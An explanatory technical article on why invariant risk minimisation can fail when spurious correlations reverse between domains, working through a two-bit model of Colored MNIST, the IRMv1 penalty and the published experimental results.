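# Why invariant risk minimisation can fail when spurious correlations reverse between training and test domains

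## What changes when a spurious correlation reverses?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources, so that the trained model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) because models often score well in training by using a pattern that later fails. Their best-known test was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red and green, in which colour predicts the label during training and predicts the opposite label at test. IRM did well on this test, but later work found closely related problems on which it does no better than ordinary training, or does worse. To explain those failures, we first need to understand what ordinary training does when a correlation changes sign, and how far a correlation has to shift before a model would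 do better without it.

### Risk and environments

A predictor is a function f that turns an input x into a prediction f(x). A loss function measures the error of one prediction; the examples below use half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the true label. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over a whole distribution of inputs and labels. Training a neural network lowers the risk in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the list of rates at which the risk changes with each adjustable number in the network, and changes those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the risk. At a minimum the gradient is zero, a fact that the practical version of IRM uses. A network can be treated as two parts in sequence. The first turns the input into a representation (a set of intermediate features), and the second, the classifier, turns the representation into a prediction.

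An environment, or domain, is a group of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one country or one camera, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way of training, ignores these groups and minimises the average loss over all the training data pooled together. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that ERM therefore exploits every correlation in the pool, robust or not. This is often the right thing to do, because any correlation is worth using if new data come from the same distribution as the old. Researchers often shuffle their data to make sure that they do. Arjovsky and colleagues give MNIST as an example. Different writers produced the original digits under different conditions, and the makers of the standard dataset mixed the writers across the training and test sets. This made the two sets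 more similar but discarded the information about what stayed stable from one writer to the next.

In a standard example, a network learns to classify photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are on green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so the network can reach a low training loss by distinguishing green backgrounds from beige ones, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two environments, in this case countries, with 80% of cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label differs between environments, while the animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in both.

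The beach cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed a commercial image recogniser missing or misclassifying cows by the sea. They then measured the effect with wildlife cameras fixed at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19% of animal images wrong at sites it had trained on and 41% wrong at new sites, although the mix of animals was similar.

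When the possible environments include some that supplied no training data, a natural way to evaluate a predictor is by its worst-case risk, which is its highest risk across all possible environments.

### A model with two bits

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to a problem small enough to solve by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The digit bit X₁, which stands for the shape of the numeral, disagrees with Y at rate α, and the colour bit X₂ independently disagrees with Y at rate β. The digit is invariant because α is the same in every environment, while colour is spurious because β varies. Colored MNIST corresponds to α = 0.25 throughout, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 at test.

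The correlation between colour and label is 1 − 2β, which is 0.8 and 0.6 in training. A classifier that predicts the label from colour alone is right with probability 1 − β, or 90% and 80% of the time. If the correlation weakens in a new environment, for example at β = 0.3, accuracy falls to 70%. If it vanishes, at β = 0.5, accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If it reverses, for example at β = 0.9, the correlation is −0.8 and accuracy is only 10%. The classifier fails because it still assumes the correlation has the same sign as in training. Colour remains informative, and anyone who knew about the reversal could be right 90% of the time by reversing the classifier's predictions.

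In practice, a shortcut can cause harm even if its correlation doesn't reverse. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Untreated patients have no tubes, so the correlation vanishes and a model that depends on it will miss the collapsed lung. The correlation would reverse only if tubes were more common in healthy patients than in sick ones.

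### What ordinary training learns

Under squared error, the best prediction for an input is the average label among all examples with that input. Pooling the two training environments in equal parts gives a colour flip rate of 0.15. Take an image whose digit and colour both point to +1. Either the label is +1 and both bits are right, which has weight 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, or the label is −1 and both are wrong, which has weight 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The average label is therefore

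(0.6375 − 0.0375) / (0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.889.

If the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, the labels +1 and −1 have weights 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 and 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and their weighted average is −0.308. By symmetry, the remaining cases differ only in sign. The ERM solution is therefore 0.889 X₁ when digit and colour agree and −0.308 X₁ when they do not.

Because of that minus sign, the output has the sign of the colour whenever the two bits conflict. Judged by sign alone, ERM has learned the colour-only classifier, with its accuracies of 90%, 80% and 10%, and the digit affects only the size of the output. The sign follows the colour because colour is the more reliable bit in training, with a pooled flip rate of 0.15 against the digit's 0.25. If colour's flip rate had been above 0.25, the sign would have followed the digit. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical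 Settings* (2021) reports a similar result in medical data, where ERM fell below chance on a flipped test environment when the artificial correlation in training was extreme, and specialised methods improved on it significantly only in such cases.

The best predictor that ignores colour is 0.5 X₁, because the average label given the digit alone is (0.75 − 0.25) X₁. In every environment, it is right 75% of the time and has a loss of 0.375. ERM does better in both training environments, with a loss of about 0.167 at β = 0.1 and 0.269 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.9, however, Kamath and colleagues calculate that ERM's loss is 0.985, which is worse than the 0.5 loss of a predictor that always outputs zero.

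More data from the same two environments would not help, because the digit-only predictor really does fit them worse. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, makes the point in general terms: a system that models the true process behind the data could well have a higher training error than one that models spurious correlations. (Lopez-Paz is one of the original authors of IRM.)

Optimising for the worst training environment instead of the average does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, a predictor trained this way is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the environments' risks, so the change only reweights the environments. In the two-bit model, all the weight goes to the environment with β = 0.2. The outputs shift to 0.846 when the bits agree and −0.143 when they do not, their signs still follow colour, and the loss at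 β = 0.9 is still 0.834. Any mixture of the two environments has a colour flip rate between 0.1 and 0.2, and throughout that range colour predicts the label better than the digit does.

### Where ignoring colour starts to pay

How large does the change in β have to be before the digit-only predictor wins? Take any fixed predictor and divide the examples into those whose colour matches the label and those whose colour does not. Within each group the average loss is a constant, because neither the predictor nor α changes. All that β does is set the sizes of the groups. With A for the average loss when colour matches and B for the average loss when it does not,

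risk at β = (1 − β) A + β B,

which is a straight line in β. For the ERM solution,

A = 0.75 × ½(1 − 0.889)² + 0.25 × ½(1 − 0.308)² ≈ 0.065,

B = 0.75 × ½(1 + 0.308)² + 0.25 × ½(1 + 0.889)² ≈ 1.087.

For the digit-only predictor A and B are both 0.375, and the line is flat.

| Colour flip rate β | Correlation of colour with label | ERM accuracy | ERM loss | Digit-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
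| 0.1 (training) | 0.8 | 90% | 0.167 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 (training) | 0.6 | 80% | 0.269 | 0.375 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 70% | 0.371 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.576 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 (test) | −0.8 | 10% | 0.985 | 0.375 |

The lines cross at β ≈ 0.30. Below that, ERM has the lower loss, even in environments where colour is much less reliable than it was in training. Ignoring colour gives a lower loss only once the correlation has fallen from its training average of 0.7 to below about 0.4. The accuracies cross slightly earlier, at β = 0.25, where colour and digit are equally reliable. Between these two values, ERM makes more mistakes but has the lower loss, because its outputs are small when colour and digit conflict.

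So the digit-only predictor can do better even without a reversal, but if a reversal is possible, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. At β = 0.5 colour is worthless, and no predictor can have a loss below 0.375. Each predictor's risk is a straight line in β, so if the line slopes, it is higher on one side of β = 0.5 than at that point. If the family of environments includes flip rates both above and below one half, every predictor therefore has a worst-case risk of at least 0.375, which the digit-only predictor attains. This argument fails without reversals. If β could be at most 0.4, the predictor fitted to β = 0.4, which makes slight use of colour, would have the lowest worst-case risk, at 0.364. Discarding colour altogether would then no longer be optimal, though the gain from using it is small.

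The same kind of trade-off appears outside the two-bit model. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study an outcome with two causes, Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, of which only C₂ is observed. A third variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, does not cause Y but carries information about the missing C₁. If C₁, C₂ and both noise terms each have a variance of 1, predicting from C₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise of variance v to X, the error of the predictor already fitted with X becomes 1.5 + v/4. The stable predictor, which uses only C₂, has a lower error only when v exceeds 2, twice the variance of the original noise in X.

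Many real shifts seem too weak for invariant features alone to predict better than all the features together. Nastl and Hardt's 2024 paper *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* compared models that used every available feature with models that used only features believed to cause the outcome, which are the usual candidates for invariant features. On all 16 tabular prediction tasks, drawn from health, employment, education and politics, the models with every feature were more accurate in the new domains. In the paper's simulations, causal features did better only under a strong shift.

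There is some dispute about how to interpret such results. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that ERM often comes first on popular benchmarks because most of them contain no shift in spurious correlations large enough to hurt it. An average can also hide such a shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy in the training domain do worse, and found some that made up more than half of the test set. For example, suppose that 85% of test images have β = 0.1 and the other 15% have β = 0.9. The overall flip rate is 0.22, which is below the crossing, so ERM has the higher accuracy on the full test set, 78% against 75%. Yet it gets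 90% of the reversed images wrong.

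## What does invariant risk minimisation ask of a model?

The average loss favours colour, so a training method needs other information to find the digit-only predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues get this from the division of the training data into environments, and IRM turns the difference between invariant and spurious features into a constraint on the model.

### The constrained problem

Write Φ for the representation, w for the classifier on top of it, and R_e(w∘Φ) for the risk in environment e of the predictor that first applies Φ and then w. The IRM problem is:

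minimise, over Φ and w, the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The first line is ordinary training. The second adds a constraint. Suppose Φ is fixed and an engineer trains a separate classifier on top of it for each environment, using only that environment's data. The constraint holds if a single classifier is optimal in every environment. In the cow and camel example, a representation that keeps the background violates the constraint. Grass is stronger evidence of a cow in the country where 90% of cows stand on it than in the country where 80% do, so the two countries need different classifiers. A representation that keeps only the animal's shape can satisfy the constraint.

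Mathematicians call this a bi-level problem because each constraint contains its own minimisation. A program that searched for Φ directly would have to find the best classifier in every environment each time it changed Φ, and the definition allows the classifier to be any function. This takes too much computation for a neural network, so researchers needed a practical version.

### Equal expected labels

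For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that inputs with the same representation must have the same expected label in every environment. Under squared loss, the best prediction for all inputs with representation h is their average label, so a classifier that is optimal in environment e must output E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h], the expected label given h in that environment. If one classifier is optimal in two environments, the two expected labels must be equal. Conversely, if they are equal, the classifier that outputs their common value is optimal in both.

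The same holds for logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), a standard choice for classification. If the average label given h is m, the best output is log((1 + m)/(1 − m)). Each value of m gives a different best output, so, as Kamath and colleagues show in their proof, the best output is the same in every environment exactly when m is. The spread of labels around that average may still differ between environments.

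This comparison applies only to values of h that occur in more than one environment. If every photograph from one country had a watermark, none from the other did, and Φ kept the watermark, no value of h would occur in both countries. The classifier could then use a separate rule for each country and still satisfy the constraint, even if both rules relied on the background.

In the two-bit model the environments overlap completely, and the constraint is easy to check.

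| What Φ keeps | Expected label at β = 0.1 | Expected label at β = 0.2 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits, when both are +1 | 0.929 | 0.846 | fails |
| Both bits, when digit is +1 and colour −1 | −0.5 | −0.143 | fails |
| Colour only, when it is +1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | fails |
| Digit only, when it is +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | holds |
| Only whether the bits agree | 0 | 0 | holds |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | holds |

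Kamath and colleagues check every way of grouping the four possible inputs and find that only the last three representations satisfy the constraint. Two of them lead to a predictor that always outputs zero, with a loss of 0.5 in each environment. The third leads to 0.5 X₁, with a loss of 0.375. IRM selects this digit-only predictor because the first line of the problem minimises the training loss. Any two different training values of β give the same result, because the averages are exact, taken over whole distributions, and even a small difference in β changes them. With a finite sample, the averages would differ slightly by chance even for the digit.

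### Its origin in causal inference

IRM descends from a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced the method, which uses the fact that if experimenters intervene on any variables in a system except the outcome Y, the distribution of Y given all of its direct causes stays the same, while its distribution given other variables may change. The method tests every subset of the measured variables to see whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and noise in every environment. It then keeps only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. With tests at the 5% level, the probability that the result includes a variable that is not a direct cause of Y is at most 5%.

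The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. The method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which individual pixels are not. IRM replaces the search over subsets with a learned representation, which can combine pixels into something like a shape.

IRM also relaxes the condition on noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

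Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.909 in the first environment and 0.952 in the second, so the regression isn't invariant. A regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Invariant causal prediction would still reject X₁, because the variance of the regression's errors changes from 10 to 20 between environments. X₁ satisfies IRM's constraint, because the expected value of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both.

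### From the constraint to a penalty

IRMv1, the practical version, replaces the constraint with a penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues first rewrite the problem as the minimisation of

the sum over environments of R_e(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e),

where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e and the penalty weight λ sets how much this matters. To find a suitable D, they restrict w to linear classifiers with squared loss, for which a formula gives the best classifier in each environment.

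An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and that best classifier, but it behaves badly. In the example with X₁ and X₂, let the representation be the pair (X₁, cX₂), where the number c controls how much of X₂ gets through, and let w = (1, 0), which predicts Y from X₁ alone. The representation is invariant only at c = 0. In the environment with σ² = 10, the best classifier for any other c is (0.091, 0.909/c), because a smaller c forces the classifier to use a larger coefficient to recover X₂. Its squared distance from (1, 0) is

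0.826 × (1 + 1/c²).

This distance is 1.65 at c = 1 and about 83 at c = 0.1, and grows without limit as c approaches zero. At c = 0, X₂ has disappeared, (1, 0) is optimal and the distance is zero. The penalty is therefore discontinuous at the solution training is meant to find, and everywhere else its slope pushes c away from that solution. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even heavy regularisation of the regression did not fix this.

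The trouble comes from a matrix inversion in the formula for the best classifier. Before the inversion, the formula is a set of equations known as the normal equations:

E_e[Φ(X) Φ(X)ᵀ] w = E_e[Φ(X) Y].

These equations hold exactly when w is a best linear classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore define D as the squared length of the difference between their two sides. In the example, D equals 100c² when σ² = 10 and 400c² when σ² = 20. Both curves are smooth and have their minimum at c = 0, so gradient descent can reach the invariant solution.

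However, training can shrink this penalty without changing any prediction. Halving every output of Φ and doubling w leaves the predictor unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Fixing w at some non-zero value and training only Φ prevents this. Nothing is lost, because Φ can absorb any transformation w would have performed.

If any non-zero w will do, we can choose w = (1, 0, …, 0). Only the first component of Φ then affects the prediction, so Φ can have a single output and w becomes the number 1. Φ is then the whole model. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this fixed w is enough when everything is linear. A linear predictor can be split into a representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if, in every environment, the risk has zero slope as the whole predictor is scaled up or down.

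Under half the squared error, the difference between the two sides of the normal equations is also the gradient of the risk with respect to w. A gradient exists for other losses too, which gives the general form of IRMv1:

minimise, over Φ, the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ × (the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) describes the penalty as a measure of how much the model could improve by slightly rescaling its outputs. The penalty is positive if multiplying every output by 1.01 or by 0.99 would lower the loss in some environment. For models with several outputs, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all of them by the same scalar, whereas Choe and colleagues give each output its own multiplier.

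For a model f under squared loss, the derivative is E_e[f(X)(f(X) − Y)]. If the model has one effective weight b, *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives the derivative as qb² − cb, where q and c are constants of the environment. In the two-bit model, the derivative for a colour-only predictor bX₂ is b² − 0.8b at β = 0.1 and b² − 0.6b at β = 0.2. The first is zero at b = 0 or 0.8 and the second at b = 0 or 0.6, so the penalty is zero in both environments only at b = 0. For the digit-only predictor aX₁, the derivative is a² − 0.5a in both environments, so the penalty is zero at a = 0.5 as well as at a = 0.

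When λ is zero, IRMv1 is ERM. As λ grows without bound, IRMv1 approaches scalar IRM, in which the derivative must be exactly zero in every training environment. Huh and Baidya (2022) note in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* that approximating this limit means raising λ during training, which makes training unstable and slow to converge. The objective can also have several local minima, so the result may depend on where training starts.

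### How training computes it

Networks usually train on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data. A mini-batch gives an unbiased estimate of the derivative, but the square of that estimate is too large on average, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel once they are squared. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the estimates from two independent mini-batches. Because the two errors are unrelated, the product is correct on average, although it can be negative on a particular step.

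```
repeat:
    loss = 0
    penalty = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw two independent mini-batches A and B from e
        gA = derivative of mean loss(w * model(x), y) over A, at w = 1
        gB = derivative of mean loss(w * model(x), y) over B, at w = 1
        loss = loss + mean loss(model(x), y) over A and B
        penalty = penalty + gA * gB
    change the model's parameters to reduce loss + λ * penalty
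```

Training never updates w, which exists only so that the program can take a derivative with respect to it. In the last line, the program must differentiate gA and gB again, this time with respect to the model's parameters, so it has to keep a record of how it computed them. The PyTorch code that Arjovsky and colleagues supply gets its two samples from the odd- and even-numbered examples of one shuffled batch, and Marr Lab's *Trainer IRM*, the documentation of a software package, also recommends splitting a single mini-batch in two. (The formula printed in the original paper sums over the b examples in a batch without dividing by b. This multiplies the penalty by b, so anyone using it would need a smaller λ.)

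The correction matters when batches are small. In the two-bit model, the digit-only predictor has a true penalty of zero, but its derivative on a single example has a variance of 0.1875. Squaring a batch's derivative overestimates the penalty, on average, by this variance divided by the batch size. The ERM predictor's variances are smaller, about 0.098 at β = 0.1 and 0.178 at β = 0.2. With fewer than 28 examples per environment in each batch, simple squaring would therefore penalise the digit-only predictor more than the ERM predictor, on average.

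*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* applies this version of the method to text by training a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. ERM and IRMv1 adjust the same weights in that study, so any difference between their results comes from the objective.

### The penalty on the ERM predictor

How strongly does the penalty count against a predictor that uses colour? The ERM solution in the two-bit model outputs ±0.889 when digit and colour agree and ±0.308 when they conflict, always with the sign of the colour. At β = 0.1, both bits match the label with probability 0.675, neither does with probability 0.025, only colour does with probability 0.225, and only the digit does with probability 0.075. The derivative is therefore

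0.675 × 0.889 × (0.889 − 1) + 0.025 × 0.889 × (0.889 + 1) + 0.225 × 0.308 × (0.308 − 1) + 0.075 × 0.308 × (0.308 + 1) ≈ −0.042.

The same sum at β = 0.2 gives +0.042. The derivative is negative at β = 0.1, where colour is more reliable than in the pooled data, so larger outputs would lower the loss there, while the positive derivative at β = 0.2 means that smaller outputs would lower it. The two derivatives cancel because the ERM predictor is optimal for the pooled data, so no rescaling can improve it there. Squaring them before adding prevents the cancellation and gives a summed penalty of 2 × 0.0424² ≈ 0.0036.

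The ERM predictor's penalty of 0.0036 is small compared with the difference in loss. ERM's losses in the two environments add up to 0.436 and the digit-only predictor's to 0.75, a gap of 0.314. The digit-only predictor has no penalty, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective only if 0.0036 λ is greater than 0.314, or λ is greater than about 87.

This threshold compares only two predictors, and when λ is near 87, neither of them minimises the objective over all possible predictors. Another predictor, 0.5 X₁ + 0.35 X₂, outputs 0.85 X₁ when the bits agree and 0.15 X₁ when they conflict. Its derivatives are −0.0175 and +0.0175.

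| Predictor | Summed loss | Summed penalty | Objective at λ = 10 | at λ = 100 | at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM solution | 0.436 | 0.0036 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 4.04 |
| 0.5 X₁ + 0.35 X₂ | 0.505 | 0.0006 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 1.12 |
| Digit only, 0.5 X₁ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At λ = 100, the digit-only predictor does better than the ERM solution but clearly worse than the mixed predictor, which still uses colour. It overtakes the mixed predictor only at λ = 400. A moderate penalty weight can therefore reduce a model's reliance on colour without removing it.

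The threshold of 87 also depends on how the loss and penalty are scaled. Using the full squared error instead of half of it would double every loss and quadruple every penalty, so the threshold would fall to about 44. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* notes that averaging the penalty over environments instead of summing it only rescales λ. If the losses were still summed, averaging the penalty over these two environments would raise the threshold from 87 to about 174. The same value of λ may therefore have a different effect in another implementation.

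### A weaker test of optimality

The derivation replaced a classifier that could be any function with one that can only multiply by a number. Huh and Baidya describe the difference in terms of small changes to a model's outputs. Under the original constraint, no small change may lower the risk in any environment, including a change that raises some outputs and lowers others. For squared loss this means that whenever the model outputs 0.5, the average label must be 0.5 in every environment, and likewise for every other output. Under IRMv1's penalty, the only change that counts is a rescaling of all the outputs together. A zero penalty therefore requires only a single equation in each environment,

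E_e[f(X) Y] = E_e[f(X)²],

in which outputs that are too large for some inputs can offset outputs that are too small for others.

Arjovsky and colleagues recognised this weakness and gave a simple example, the model that outputs zero for every input. Rescaling zero gives zero, so the risk never changes and the penalty is always zero. Suppose, though, that 60% of the labels are +1 in one environment and 80% in another, with the rest −1. A model that ignores its input should output the average label, which is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so the zero model is not an invariant predictor.

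They expected the loss term to rule out this model, since almost any useful predictor has a lower loss. More generally, they argued that minimising the loss would push Φ towards representations for which the fixed multiplier is optimal among all classifiers, linear or not. But they left open whether some non-invariant predictor could have both a low loss and a small penalty. Kamath and colleagues prove that every invariant predictor passes the scalar test, but some non-invariant predictors pass too, including one that uses colour in some versions of the two-bit model. Khezeli, Blaas, Soboczenski and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, likewise point to counterexamples in which the penalty is arbitrarily small although the representation is not invariant.

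## What did the Colored MNIST experiment show?

This weakness does no harm on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where Kamath and colleagues find that scalar IRM selects the same digit-only predictor, 0.5 X₁, as the original constrained problem. But that result assumes exact averages and a perfect search for the best predictor. In the actual experiment, a neural network has to learn to recognise digits from a limited number of images, and gradient descent may reach a different solution.

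### How the images get their labels and colours

MNIST consists of greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues give each image a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then reverse each label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. Finally, they colour images red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that each image gets the opposite colour with probability β (0.1 or 0.2 in training, 0.9 at test). Most images labelled 1 are therefore red in training and green at test.

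Choe and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, dividing 50,000 images between the training environments and keeping 10,000 for the test. They shrank each image to 14 by 14 pixels and stored it in two channels, one for red and one for green. The network therefore receives 392 numbers and can detect the colour from which half contains non-zero values.

The 25% label noise makes the digit a less reliable predictor than colour in both training environments. Without the noise, the digit would predict the label perfectly and colour would add nothing. Because colour is assigned from the final label, after the noise is added, it carries information about which labels the noise has reversed. If it depended on the preliminary label instead, it would give no information about the final label beyond what the digit provides, and the best predictor in every environment would not use it.

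### The 2019 results

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The first three rows are averages over ten runs by Arjovsky and colleagues. IRMv1's test accuracy varied the most, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The greyscale network had the same kind of training but no colour to exploit, and IRMv1 came within about six points of its accuracy on the reversed data.

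Under the two-bit model, ERM should reach 85% accuracy in training and 10% at test, but the network reached 87.4% and 17.1%. No rule that uses only the digit's class and the colour can average more than 85% in training, so the extra 2.4 points presumably come from memorising individual images. At test, the network did not always follow colour. We would expect 17.1% accuracy if it followed the digit on about 11% of the images where digit and colour predict different labels.

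A similar calculation shows where IRMv1 lost accuracy. Let a be the share of images on which the network predicts the digit's class when the colour agrees with it, and let q be the corresponding share when the colour conflicts. The probabilities in the two-bit model then give

training accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6a − 0.1q,

test accuracy = 0.25 − 0.15a + 0.65q.

IRMv1's accuracies of 70.8% and 66.9% correspond to a ≈ 0.91 and q ≈ 0.85. The two shares would be equal if the network ignored colour, so some reliance on colour remained. For the greyscale network both are about 0.96 or 0.97, which means that IRMv1 also recognised the digits less reliably. (These estimates assume that memorisation did not raise the training accuracies.)

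Arjovsky and colleagues also checked for invariance directly. Their network has a single output, so they could plot the proportion of images labelled 1 at each output value, with a separate curve for each environment. An invariant predictor would have the same curve in every environment. IRMv1's curves were closer together than ERM's but still differed at extreme outputs, where there were few images. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that the samples there were too small for training to detect these differences.

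The benchmark cannot show that only IRM would work. Some older methods take images with the same label and try to make their features follow the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that such a method could in principle do equally well on Colored MNIST, because the mix of digits and the proportions of the two labels are the same in all three environments. The method could fail if the mix of digits changed, whereas IRM's constraint concerns only the expected label given the features.

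### The network and the timing of the penalty

The 2019 paper describes the networks only as multilayer perceptrons, which are made of fully connected layers, and gives no value for the penalty weight λ in this experiment. Choe and colleagues, who based their code on the original, give the best published description of the settings. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units, although Kamath and colleagues describe the original as having only one. They train it for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, with λ set to 1 for the first 100 steps and 10,000 after that.

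*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the method, describes a similar jump in the original code, from zero to the full weight. Its author, who was still looking for settings that made training stable, thinks the important thing is that training effectively starts as ERM.

The two-bit model suggests why. An untrained network's outputs are usually close to zero, and a predictor that always outputs zero has no penalty. For the digit-only predictor aX₁ (where a is now the size of the output), the IRMv1 objective in the two training environments is

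a² − a + 1 + 2λa²(a − 0.5)².

At λ = 10,000, the objective has a minimum at a ≈ 0.0001, which is practically the zero predictor. It rises to about 79 at a = 0.25 before falling to 0.75 at the solution we want, a = 0.5. Gradient descent in small steps cannot cross this barrier. At λ = 1, the objective falls all the way from a = 0 to a = 0.5. A period of nearly ordinary training therefore moves the outputs away from zero before the large penalty takes effect. But it also requires choosing when to raise λ, as well as how far.

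### Variations on the benchmark

Choe and colleagues repeated the experiment with other flip rates, noise levels and numbers of classes. They kept the test flip rate for colour at 0.9 in most of these variations and averaged their results over ten runs.

The experiment first varied the gap between the two training environments' colour flip rates while keeping their average at 0.2. With no gap, colour is as stable in training as the digit, so no method can tell from the data which will change. In the exact two-bit model, any gap is enough for IRM to find the digit. In the experiment, IRMv1 had higher test accuracy than ERM as soon as there was a gap, but it did better than guessing only once the gap reached about 0.05. Its accuracy kept rising as the gap widened and eventually came close to the greyscale network's 70.6%.

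One likely reason is that the penalty on a predictor that uses colour shrinks quickly as the environments become more alike. For the ERM solution at an average flip rate of 0.2, the summed penalty in the two-bit model is about 0.21 times the square of the gap between the environments' flip rates, which gives 0.0021 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.0005 for a gap of 0.05. Halving the gap therefore weakens this penalty as much as dividing λ by four.

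Another variation made the digit a less stable predictor of the label by giving the training environments different label noise rates, which averaged 25%. The colour flip rates stayed at 0.1 and 0.2. When the noise rates were 0.05 apart, IRMv1 reached 70.4% test accuracy, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. When they were 0.1 apart, the digit's relationship to the label varied as much as colour's did, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Larger differences lowered it further, towards ERM's accuracy.

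Choe and colleagues find this result encouraging because IRMv1 tolerates a digit that is only approximately invariant. The result also shows how the method can fail, since IRMv1 favours the feature that varies less between the training environments, which may not be the one that stays reliable later. Suppose two hospitals differ greatly in how accurately they label their X-rays but only slightly in how often a scanner marking accompanies the disease. IRMv1 could then rely on the marking, and its predictions would be worse than chance at a third hospital where the link between marking and disease is reversed.

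The remaining variations compare both methods with ERM trained on data without the spurious feature.

| Variation | ERM, test | IRMv1, test | ERM without the spurious feature, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, original design | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Weaker colour (training flip rates 0.35 and 0.45) | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| No label noise | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |
| Five classes | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
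| Ten classes | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| Text, with punctuation in place of colour | 30.4% | 61.4% | 61.5% |

When colour was weaker, ERM did surprisingly badly. Colour was less reliable than the digit in training, so in the two-bit model the sign of ERM's output follows the digit and its test accuracy should be 75%. The actual network reached only 61.6%. Its training accuracy was 81.5%, more than the digit and colour together can explain, so it had again memorised some of the images. A reversal can thus hurt ERM even when its ideal solution would classify by the digit. IRMv1 removed the problem here, but in the version without label noise it did slightly worse than ERM, even after 10,000 training steps.

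IRMv1's lead narrows as the number of classes grows, although the network without colour does equally well with two, five or ten classes. Choe and colleagues suggest that summing squared gradients over more outputs, without adjusting the scale of each, makes the penalty less effective. Adding environments did not help: with flip rates spread between 0.1 and 0.3, test accuracy was 70.1% for two environments and 68.4% for ten. Extra environments within the same range bring the flip rates closer together on average, which may explain the slight decline.

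In the text version, the task is to tell positive sentences from negative ones. In training, positive sentences usually end with a full stop and negative ones with an exclamation mark. The test data reverses this pattern. IRMv1 almost matched a model that never saw the added punctuation, though the simple word-averaging model was not very accurate to start with.

### Choosing the settings

A network's result on Colored MNIST depends heavily on λ and the other settings, so it also depends on how the experimenter chooses them. For the 2019 table, Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRMv1 networks with randomly drawn settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, they then kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. The selection of the IRMv1 network therefore used labelled data from the reversed environment,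 which would not be available where the method is meant to be used. Choe and colleagues chose the settings for their text experiment similarly, by the lowest accuracy over three test sets, one of which was reversed.

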